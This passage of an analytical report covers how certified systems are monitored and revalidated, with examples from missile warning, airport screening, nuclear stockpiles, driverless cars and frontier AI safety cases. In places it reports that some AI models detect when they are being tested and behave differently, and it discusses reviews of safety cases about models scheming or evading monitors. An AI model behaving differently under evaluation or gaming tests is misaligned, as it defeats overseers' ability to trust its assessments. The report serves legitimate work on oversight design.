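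When evidence is weak, an easier option is to claim less reliability. Experts assessing the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain could not agree that its protection software would fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Bishop and colleagues report that regulators accepted a limit of 1 in 1,000 after a wider review of the plant, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut down the reactor. Later tests supported the 1 in 1,000 claim.

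Missile warning could use the same approach, because satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars separately track the missile. If each missed 1 attack in 100 independently, both would miss only 1 in 10,000, and testers would need about 300 successful tests of each instead of 30,000 of the pair. But Littlewood and Strigini warned in an earlier paper that separately built systems tend to fail on the same difficult cases. An enemy would also try to disable both, so together they would probably miss more than 1 attack in 10,000.

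### The false warnings of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's displays showed a massive Soviet attack. According to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computers. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir in which an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and told him of 250 missiles, then 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call President Carter, the aide phoned again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that officers cancelled the alert because neither the radars nor the satellites showed an attack.

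NORAD constantly tested its communication lines to other command posts by sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip began replacing zeros with twos. Bomber crews started their engines. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers rejected the warning within minutes because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts received different numbers.

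NORAD then ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the error returned, and bomber crews started their engines again. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, says that a program change meant to recognise a repeat of the error did not immediately identify it.

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 came from the sensors. Forden, Podvig and Postol (*False alarm, nuclear danger*, 2000) think high clouds above an American missile base reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared detectors. The system reported five launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of checking satellite warnings, decided that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and took no action.

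Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that Petrov could neither have ordered a launch nor stopped one, and that Soviet procedures required several confirmations. Petrov is still often credited with preventing a war.

These incidents suggest that recertification has to cover much more than the classifier. A perfect classifier would not have prevented the errors of 1979 and 1980, which arose in testing and communications. Officers caught both by checking the sensors directly. The Cato Institute notes that satellite data also reassured Russian leaders in 1995, when a research rocket caused a false alert, but in 1983 a satellite system was the source of the error. If operators saw only a classifier's combined verdict on all the sensor data, they could no longer check the sensors directly.

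The incidents also show how a habit that stops false alarms could cause a miss. Petrov's reasoning was sound for a cloud reflection, but it would also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles. Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether the American controllers, who had quickly recognised bad data, could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come first.

### Substitutes for an attack

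Simulated attacks are the only way to get tens of thousands of cases, but they contain only what their designers thought of. Soviet designers chose a low viewing angle for their satellites so that the atmosphere would absorb unwanted sunlight, but at that angle high clouds could reflect sunlight into the sensors. A simulator built on the designers' assumptions would have left out the reflections that caused the false alarm. A simulated attack might similarly leave out a new kind of missile or decoy, and a classifier trained on the same simulator could score perfectly despite the omission.

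Replayed recordings contain real sensor noise and signals from real missiles. American satellites already compared each heat signal with signals from earlier Soviet missiles, so engineers had recordings to work from. Replaying these is a good way to check that an updated classifier still recognises what the previous version did. But the recordings are of old missiles, made with old sensors, and they can't show how the classifier would respond to a missile that nobody has launched yet.

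Space launches and conventional missile firings test the live sensors with real rockets. On 15 March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The system had detected a real launch, and officers had to work out that it was harmless.

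Peaceful launches are too few to establish a low miss rate. If the classifier correctly tracked 300 in a year, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1% on the miss rate, and reaching 1 in 10,000 would take a century at that pace. These launches may also be easier to detect than an attack, because missiles on exercises usually fly a few at a time, whereas an attack could involve hundreds, along with jamming or strikes on the sensors. The right answer for every peaceful launch is "no attack", so these cases can show that the system detects rockets but not that it would recognise an attack.

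Engineers could also inject false data or faults into the live chain to test the computers, communications and people together. The false alerts of 1979 and June 1980 show the danger. After the 1979 alert, NORAD moved software testing to a separate $16 million site. This made testing safer, but a copy at another site can't reveal a faulty chip in the operational computer. NORAD also changed its line-test messages so that they no longer looked like warnings. This made it harder for another fault to turn one into a false alert, but the messages no longer tested whether a warning in the real format would get through.

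### Planted threats at airports

Airports have long planted simulated rare events in screeners' everyday work. In threat image projection, software adds stored X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives to images of passengers' bags. Many countries require it, and airports use the results to find screeners who miss too many threats. If a screener misses 30 of 300 planted threats, the airport can estimate a miss rate of about 10%, even if no real bomb ever passes through.

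That estimate applies only to planted images. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had screeners assess a representative sample of these images, and 24% had visible flaws. If a screener caught 95% of the flawed images but only 70% of the realistic ones, the measured rate would be 0.24 × 95% + 0.76 × 70% = 76%, which would overstate how well the screener detects realistic threats. A classifier could also learn to recognise such flaws, just as the hip-fracture model relied on differences between scanners.

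Planting threats might also keep people attentive, since people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of real targets in cancer screening and airport baggage well below 1%.

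According to the review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, part of the cause is that people become less willing to report a target when targets become rare, so they make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections. They also look at fewer objects in each image. Someone who monitored only false alarms would think that performance had improved.

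The evidence is mixed on whether planted targets fix this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a study that tried seven remedies. The only one that raised detection was giving people occasional bursts of frequent targets and telling them whether they were right, but this also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in a simulation of breast screening, planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people check the images.

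Planting a simulated attack in a nuclear warning centre's data would be much riskier than planting a gun in a suitcase image. A screener who reports a planted gun can learn at once that it was a test, but a warning crew might alert bombers before anyone told them it was a test. A crew that saw a simulated attack every week and never a real one might also come to assume that every attack on the screen was a test.

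Testing the classifier without involving the crew would be safer. Engineers could send live sensor data to a separate computer, add simulated missiles there and run a copy of the classifier on the result. This would test it against current clouds and sensor noise, although the missiles would still be simulated. The link would have to be one-way, so that test data could not enter the live system as it did in 1979.

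### Learning that alarms are always false

Retraining on operational data can make a warning system worse at detecting attacks even as it raises fewer false alarms. Every alarm so far has been false, so every new example has the label "no attack". A model trained only on these examples would make the fewest errors by never raising an alarm.

Mixing in simulated attacks slows this down but may not prevent it. Suppose the original training data included 100 simulated attacks and 100 harmless events with the same pattern of heat signals. The model gives the pattern a 50% probability of being an attack, and it raises an alarm above 30%. Each year engineers add 80 false alarms with this pattern to the data, which is about the number of possible threats that NORAD and the other command posts evaluated in 1979. The probability falls to 36% after one year and 28% after two, so the model stops raising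 alarms. After ten years it is 10%. False alarms have fallen, and nobody has seen the model miss an attack because no attack has occurred.

Bayes' rule shows which part of the calculation the new data should affect:

odds of attack given the signal = [P(signal | attack) / P(signal | no attack)] × odds of attack beforehand

Operating a warning system shows how often clouds, rockets and faults produce a given signal, which is evidence about P(signal | no attack), but it provides almost no evidence about P(signal | attack). The prior odds of an attack depend on intelligence and the political situation, so engineers should not let the mix of training examples set them. They can keep the weight of attack examples in the training data fixed, however many false alarms they add.

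This would not solve the problem if harmless events look like attacks. Once engineers learn that clouds can look like a launch, they should trust that signal less, even though a real launch might produce it too. More information would then help more than a higher threshold. Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite in 1984 to view the American missile fields from a different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections.

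An authority should therefore not approve a retrained version of the classifier just because it raises fewer false alarms. It should test the old and new versions on the same simulated and recorded attacks, none of which the developers have seen, and examine every attack that only the new version misses. The authority also has to add new cases as weapons and sensors change, because the classifier's own record will never contain them.

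## Why does periodic revalidation remain necessary?

Monitoring compares chosen signals with a chosen reference, so a system can get worse in ways that never raise an alert. Periodic revalidation limits how long such a decline can last. It is also the best way to find out how much the monitors miss.

### What monitoring cannot detect

Some faults don't affect the monitored signals, as when a new virus changed what a hazy X-ray meant but not how it looked. Other faults appear only in rare conditions. Suppose the hospital keeps an old X-ray machine in storage for emergencies, and a software update has made the model unreliable on that machine's images. Monitoring everyday use can't reveal this, because nobody uses the machine until an emergency fills the other rooms.

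The reference can also go out of date. In the design that Zheng and colleagues propose for vehicles and robots, earlier testing supplies both the failure modes that a monitor looks for and the thresholds at which it acts. If those tests no longer represent the system's surroundings, the failure modes and thresholds may be wrong too. Automatically updating the reference causes a different problem, because a monitor that compares each month only with the previous one can miss a slow decline, just as a series of small system updates can each pass a test against the last version. A fixed reference would catch that decline, but over time it would also produce more alerts about harmless changes. Engineers who reset it to stop those alerts might accept a real decline as normal.

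Sometimes the requirement itself becomes outdated. The hospital certified its model to catch 90% of bacterial pneumonia cases. If a new drug makes recognising viral pneumonia just as important, the model could still meet its target, with every monitor reading normal, but no longer do what doctors need.

Finally, a lack of alerts can mean either that the model is behaving well or that the monitor is broken. According to a blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that helps guard against chemical and biological misuse, which the company had not noticed earlier. A monitor can also work properly but cover too little. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists an episode in which agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions. Coverage can shrink even if nobody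 changes the monitor. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

### How long hidden faults last

A simple model shows how much these gaps matter. Suppose monitoring can detect a share *c* of faults and finds them after an average delay *m*. Only a revalidation can find the rest, and revalidations take place at intervals of *T*. As with reinvestigations, a hidden fault waits half the interval, *T*/2, on average. The average time a fault goes undetected is then

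*cm* + (1 − *c*)*T*/2

The table gives this average in years, with a monitoring delay of 0.1 years, or about five weeks.

| Time between revalidations | No monitoring | Monitoring covers 80% of faults | Monitoring covers 95% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.50 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 2 years | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| 1 year | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

With 80% coverage, moving from a five-year interval to a yearly one cuts the average time a fault goes undetected from 0.58 to 0.18 years. Making the monitor ten times faster instead would cut it only to 0.51 years, because most of that time comes from faults the monitor cannot detect. Without revalidation, those faults could last as long as the model stays in use. The "no monitoring" column also applies if the monitor fails and nobody notices.

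The model assumes that faults arise at a steady rate, persist until someone finds them and do equal harm. Above all, it assumes that a revalidation finds every fault. If each revalidation instead has only a 50% chance of finding each hidden fault, independently of earlier attempts, the average wait for a hidden fault rises from *T*/2 to 1.5*T*. The overall average then becomes 0.38 years with yearly revalidation and 1.58 years with revalidation every five years.

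However, repeated tests are seldom independent. If the hospital's annual test never includes images from the machine in storage, it will miss that fault every year. Running the same test more often would not reveal the fault, so the hospital would do better to change the test.

### The yearly assessment of nuclear weapons

The United States both monitors its nuclear weapons continually and reviews them on a schedule. It carried out its 1,030th and last nuclear test on 23 September 1992, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and has since had to judge without such tests whether the weapons would work. Engineers take sample weapons from the stockpile for inspection. They also fly some with measuring equipment in place of the nuclear package, according to NNSA (2022), the agency that maintains the weapons. Simulations draw on these results and on data from the old underground tests.

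The government could have relied on this surveillance and reviewed a weapon only when inspectors found a defect. Instead, the law requires a yearly assessment of every type of weapon in the stockpile, whether or not anyone has reported a problem. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress*, the heads of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command must each report by 1 December. A laboratory head's report has to cover:

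- whether any problem requires an underground nuclear test, and why nothing else would resolve it;
- whether the scientific tools and methods behind the assessment are adequate;
- what the laboratory's "red teams" found when they challenged its conclusions, with experts from both of the other laboratories taking part;
- which investigations of significant findings were under way during the year.

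Weapons surveillance supplies much of the evidence. Sandia Lab News describes staff working all year on the data behind their director's letter reporting the results. But inspecting more weapons would not establish whether the inspection methods are adequate or give outside experts a chance to dispute the laboratory's reasoning, both of which the law requires every year.

The content of the assessment has also changed. Los Alamos National Laboratory reports that early letters were only a few pages long and drew heavily on staff's recent experience of nuclear testing. A short letter based on that experience would have become less convincing each year as memories faded and new experimental facilities and computers became available.

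By 2022 the directors had certified for 25 years that the weapons were safe and effective and needed no further nuclear testing. An uncritical review would have reached the same answer every time, so this record doesn't prove that the yearly assessment works. Knowing how often a red team had changed a director's conclusion would be more informative, but the current letters are classified.

An AI model is easier to revalidate than a warhead in one important respect, because engineers can run a copy of it on thousands of cases, whereas the laboratories can't set off even one of the weapons they assess.

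### Outside reviews of Anthropic's monitoring

Anthropic monitors its staff's internal use of AI models, but it also publishes periodic assessments of the risk its models pose. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July and includes unreleased models. It gives a low rating to the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend.

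METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

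The review gave the judgement of informed outsiders but did not measure how much the monitors miss. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Even so, the review assessed the quality of the monitoring that generates the alerts, which alerts alone could not reveal.

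METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about how well Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February edition, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. For the August edition, the reviewers had access to extensive non-public data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. People can therefore disagree about whether a system has crossed a threshold, even when they have the same data.

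METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than a single assessment when it releases a model. One advantage is that periodic assessment can cover models that staff already use but the public does not. If only a release triggered a review, a company could use a model internally for months before anyone outside examined it.

### The case against scheduled tests

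Scheduled revalidation has serious weaknesses, and American officials had good reasons to give up scheduled reinvestigations. One weakness is that tests can become outdated. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score so close to the maximum that the tests no longer distinguish a capable model from a more capable one. Repeating such a test every year would cost money and reveal very little.

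People can also prepare for a test when they know its date. A cleared employee might pay off a debt shortly before a reinvestigation and borrow again afterwards. Developers who know what a test contains can tune a model to pass it. Some models can detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that this behaviour may be more common than it believes.

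Revalidation also takes experts' time. At two minutes per label, a radiologist would need 137 hours to produce the 4,100 labels needed to detect a two-point fall in the share of pneumonia cases that the X-ray model catches. Revalidating 20 such models yearly would take about 2,700 hours, more than a radiologist works in a year. Without enough experts, tests fall behind schedule, as reinvestigations did.

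That time might be better spent on improving the monitoring. In the table above, a model with 95% coverage and revalidation every five years has an average undetected time of 0.22 years, close to the 0.18 years for 80% coverage and yearly revalidation. If raising coverage to 95% takes less time than four extra revalidations every five years, the operator should probably raise coverage.

But the operator has to know that coverage is 95%. As with record checks, the surest way to find out is a full re-examination, and one may not be enough. If a revalidation finds five faults, four of which the monitors had already flagged, estimated coverage is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 99%. The operator can narrow that range only by continuing to revalidate.

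Staleness and preparation are better reasons to improve the tests than to abandon them. Testers can keep their cases secret and replace some of them each time. They can also test on a random date within each year, so that nobody can prepare for a particular day. This raises the average time between a hidden fault appearing and the next test only from six months to seven.

### Choosing the interval

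The best interval depends on how much harm a fault does, how often faults arise and how many of them the monitors cover. Let *R* be the cost of a revalidation, λ the number of new faults a year and *h* the harm that one fault does in a year. If each revalidation finds every hidden fault, the yearly cost of revalidations and hidden faults together is

*R*/*T* + λ(1 − *c*)*hT*/2

A longer interval reduces the first part and increases the second. The total is lowest when

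*T* = √[2*R* / (λ(1 − *c*)*h*)]

Suppose a revalidation costs $200,000, a new fault arises every two years on average, and each fault does $1 million of harm a year until someone finds it. These invented figures illustrate how the interval between revalidations depends on each factor.

| Situation | Best interval |
|---|---|
| Monitoring covers 80% of faults | 2 years |
| The same, but each fault does four times as much harm | 1 year |
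| The same, but faults arise four times as often | 1 year |
| Monitoring covers 95% of faults | 4 years |
| No working monitor | 11 months |

Better monitoring therefore justifies a longer interval between revalidations, but some periodic revalidation is still needed unless coverage is perfect. The operator doesn't need exact figures to choose the interval. In the first row, the total cost is $200,000 a year at the best interval and $250,000 at half or double that interval.

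Coverage is usually the hardest number to estimate. If the operator bases the estimate on only the five faults from the earlier example, coverage could be as low as 28%, and the best interval would then be about one year instead of two. A sensible approach would be to start with the shorter interval and lengthen it if later revalidations find few faults that the monitors missed.

The formula is less suitable when a single failure could be catastrophic. An average can make a rare disaster look acceptable, and nobody can reliably estimate the yearly harm from a missile classifier that would miss an attack. In such cases, the authority should set the interval to the longest time it could accept a hidden fault. On a two-year schedule, a fault that arises the day after a revalidation lasts nearly two years, even though the average is one.

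### What a full revalidation should contain

A revalidation that only repeated the monitors' measurements on a larger sample would miss the same failures, so testers have to add cases that rarely come up in ordinary use. For the X-ray model, these would include images from the machine in storage, images of patients with rare diseases, and images that testers expect the model to get wrong. The hospital should report these results separately from accuracy on a random sample of current patients.

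The labels used to score the model need checking too. Two radiologists could independently label the new images without seeing the model's output, then relabel some of the images from the original test. If they now disagree with 6% of the old labels, perhaps because diagnostic rules have changed, the hospital can't use those labels to detect a two-point fall in accuracy.

Reviewers also have to check whether the model is still useful. Doctors may have started using it for decisions that the certificate doesn't cover, or a newer test may have made it unnecessary. The reviewers should not be people who built the model or whose budget depends on it. Like the weapons laboratories' red teams, they should be assigned to find weaknesses in the case for keeping it.

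Finally, testers should check the monitors by planting faults in a copy of the whole system. They might rotate some images, swap two patients' records, or make the model miss pneumonia in one age group. If the monitors detect 40 of 50 planted faults, coverage is about 80% for faults of those kinds. Coverage of real faults is probably lower, because engineers tend to plant faults they have already thought of and built monitors to detect. Outside reviewers should therefore choose some of the faults and keep them secret from the monitoring team until the test is over.

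## How could monitoring results decide whether a certificate stands?

An alert can affect a certificate only if someone has decided beforehand what the alert would mean. One way is to attach each monitor to a claim in the assurance case. When a reading crosses the monitor's threshold, the authority knows which claim has lost support and must decide whether the certificate still stands.

### Dynamic assurance cases

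The assurance case for the X-ray model rests on a claim that the model catches 90% of pneumonia cases and an assumption that future images will resemble the test images. In a dynamic assurance case, the hospital also states what evidence would undermine each claim or assumption, so that the case stays in use after the model is approved. The hospital might decide to doubt the 90% claim if the model catches fewer than 170 of the next 200 confirmed cases, and to doubt the assumption if more than 20% of images come from portable machines. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) introduced the idea with an example from aviation.

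A later paper, *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024), calculates what a crossed threshold means for overall risk. Its invented example is an aircraft that taxis using a neural network to work out its position from camera images. If the runway markings are hard to see, a safeguard should stop the aircraft from relying on the network. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests (75%), and the threshold is two failures in ten taxi operations.

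The operator then delays the safeguard to save time on the runway, and it fails in four of ten uses. Combining these results with the tests gives a success rate of 30 in 42, or 71%. After allowing for more frequent trouble with the markings, Denney and Pai estimate that the chance of running off the side of the runway has risen from 16 to 24 per million operations. That risk is still classed as "low", so the change may be acceptable. But if the operator delays the emergency braking too, the chance rises to 240 per million, which exceeds the approved limit even if no aircraft has left the runway.

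This calculation underestimates the risk if the delay has made the old tests irrelevant. Those tests supply three-quarters of the data behind the 71%, but the safeguard worked only 60% of the time in service.

### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, linked to a claim in the safety case (an assurance case about safety). As Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, lagging indicators count events that have already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, are meant to give warning before a crash. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone. If an indicator breaches its threshold,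 a company might slow its vehicles, keep them out of certain areas or ground the whole fleet while engineers correct the software and the safety case.

A breach means the claim is false, but a claim can also be false without one. Ratiu and colleagues list 11 ways the approach could fail. For example, it may be impossible for any set of indicators to cover every hazard on public roads, and a leading indicator may not leave enough time to respond.

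Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves. One check would raise an alert if a crash occurred without warning from any lower-level indicator. Another would raise an alert if new breaches arrived before engineers had finished analysing earlier ones. These checks would help a company improve its indicators, but the first can reveal an unknown hazard only after a crash, which may have hurt someone. Neither check has yet been validated in practice.

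### Safety cases for frontier AI

Several researchers want similar arrangements for the most capable AI models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes a "living" safety case, in which developers compare each new version with the previous one, date their evidence, set alert thresholds and keep a way to roll back. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioned specifications that change with the model, its training data and the evidence from its use.

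Current practice seems less developed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the literature on AI alignment safety cases for neglecting what happens after release, and recalls an older complaint about safety cases that become "shelf-ware". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's statement that it may update its safety cases if monitoring after release makes this necessary. The company gives little detail about when that would be, so an alert might not oblige it to act.

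Developers also have an incentive to write a safety case that passes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The argument assumed that such harm would require stealth on par with the most skilled humans. The reviewers noted that in 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes without any stealth. An indicator linked to the model's stealth would miss such harm. The reviewers also wanted the case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

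UL 4600 has a related weakness. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), it leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case. An outside reviewer should therefore approve the claims and thresholds before monitoring starts.

### California's permits for driverless cars

*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots that work alongside people, reports that dynamic safety cases are still rarely used in practice. California has tried part of the approach on driverless cars. Under rules adopted in April 2026, a company must describe its safety case to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to get a permit. The department's *Final Statement of Reasons* says companies must refine the case throughout the system's life.

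The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists the changes that require a new approval with an updated safety case, including new types of road, new areas and an increase of more than 15 miles per hour in top speed. Retraining the driving software requires a new approval only if it leads to one of these changes. Testing permits last two years, but permits for commercial use have no expiry date.

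The DMV can also respond to problems in stages. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Now it can limit a company's fleet size, operating hours or area, or require a person in the car. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data on how it has fixed the problem.

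On 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Three had entered a construction closure, and another had apparently tried to get around a highway patrol traffic break. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) reports that restrictions and corrective actions after similar incidents in May had not solved the problem, and that the ban will last until Waymo shows that a fix works.

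The ban is like a condition on a person's clearance, because Waymo kept its permit but could no longer do everything the permit had allowed. But in its public explanation, the DMV cited incidents on the road and did not mention a breached indicator in Waymo's safety case, so the episode is better evidence for graded restrictions than for indicators.

### An illustrative scheme for a radar-warning classifier

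The figures in this illustrative scheme are invented. A radar tracks 2,000 objects a day, and a classifier flags any that might be missiles. An older filter based on fixed rules serves as a fallback, but it wrongly flags about 20 objects a day, compared with two for the classifier.

For the entry test, an independent team runs the classifier on 3,000 independent attack scenarios that its developers have not seen. The classifier must detect every attack. If it does, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The team repeats the test with weaker radar echoes, and the classifier still passes when the echoes are 20% weaker. The fallback must also pass the attack test.

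The assurance case then links each claim to a monitored signal:

| Claim | Reading that would undermine it | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses at most 1 in 1,000 missiles | At least 4 misses a week among 700 simulated missiles, added to live data on a separate computer | Urgent |
| It wrongly flags at most 1 in 1,000 harmless objects | At least 25 false flags a week, when 14 are normal | Serious |
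| Radar data still resemble the test data | Echoes from known satellites are 5%, 10% or 20% weaker than at certification | Routine, serious or urgent |
| The system is the one the team tested | Any answer changes on 500 stored tracks | Urgent |

If the true rates were exactly at the claimed limits, chance alone would trigger each of the first two alerts only about once every three or four years. Every alert has a reviewer and a deadline, and a missed deadline has a consequence:

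| Alert | Reviewer | Deadline | If nobody decides in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Engineer at the radar site | 14 days | The alert becomes serious |
| Serious | Independent test team | 3 days | The fallback runs alongside the classifier |
| Urgent | Duty officer, then the certifying authority | 1 hour, then 24 hours | The fallback replaces the classifier |

Reviewers give each alert one of ODNI's four statuses, applied here to the certificate: the alert is open, no action was taken, conditions were added to the certificate, or the certificate was suspended or revoked. They separately record whether the alert was correct.

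New weights, sensors or uses require the retests listed earlier, even without an alert. The certificate also expires after a year, the longest the authority is willing to risk a fault going unnoticed. Renewing it requires a full revalidation with new attack scenarios, because no signal in the table would respond to a new type of missile that the simulations left out.

### A slow sensor change

Suppose a part in the radar wears out and the echoes weaken by one percentage point a week. In week 5 a routine alert reaches the site engineer, who orders a new part and closes the alert with no action on the certificate. In week 10 a serious alert goes to the test team. The part won't arrive until week 22, but the weakening will reach the 20% limit in week 20. The authority therefore adds a condition that the fallback must run alongside the classifier from week 18. The new part counts as a changed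 sensor, so the condition stays until the classifier passes a retest with the new part.

Counting false flags might not have revealed this decline. The count might even have fallen, which would have been reassuring, because a classifier that receives fainter echoes may flag fewer objects of every kind.

### A supplier's update

Suppose the supplier installs a new version overnight and calls it a minor repair. In the morning, the new version gives different answers for 9 of the 500 stored tracks, which raises an urgent alert. The duty officer restores the certified version from a copy kept on site. The certificate still stands because it never covered the new version.

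The supplier then asks the authority to certify the update. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the term "assurance renewal" for deciding whether a changed system can inherit an earlier safety claim, and describes trying an update without immediately giving it full authority. The operator runs the new version in the background for a month, and false flags fall from 14 a week to 7. But it misses two of 3,000 new attack scenarios, whereas the certified version misses none. That puts the upper limit on its miss rate at about 2.1 in 1,000, so the authority refuses to certify it even though it raises fewer false flags.

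### Where the comparison with people fails

Copies of a model tend to fail together. If ten officers each independently have a 5% chance of missing a warning sign, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 10 trillion. If ten copies of a classifier with the same 5% miss rate receive the same data, the chance that all ten miss it is still 5%. People with the same training can share mistakes too, but rarely to the same extent. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. California now requires companies to report whether several of their cars became stuck at once, as Waymo's did during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

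An alert about one copy of an AI system should prompt a review of every copy, whereas one officer's drunk-driving arrest is no reason to suspend the rest of the unit. After California banned Waymo from freeways, the company also restricted freeway driving in its other markets (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Models are easier to test and repair than people. An operator can run a copy through 3,000 simulated attacks overnight, without its consent, while the original keeps working, and can restore last month's version if the new one is worse. Investigators can't do either with a person, and reinvestigations are slow and intrusive. There is therefore less reason to give up scheduled tests for models than for people, at least where testers already have suitable test cases.

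An update can also change a model so much that it is effectively no longer the one that was certified, whereas a cleared engineer who changes her name or job is still the person whose past investigators examined.

Continuous vetting also relies on banks, courts and police, which keep records on people for their own purposes. AI models have no equivalent records, so most evidence comes from the operator or supplier, and either may prefer not to find a fault. Before the 2026 rules, California's DMV learned of stuck driverless cars only from social media and the news. Police there can now issue notices when a driverless car breaks traffic law. This creates an outside record, but the company has to forward each notice to the DMV. No outside body could keep a similar record for a secret missile-warning system.

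A colleague can usually take over from a suspended officer, but there may be no adequate substitute for a warning system. Suppose a fault makes a missile-warning classifier miss 5% of missiles, while officers working without it would miss 15%. Suspending the classifier would triple the number of missed missiles. The authority should therefore measure how well the alternative works before issuing the certificate, and later suspend the classifier only if the alternative would do better.
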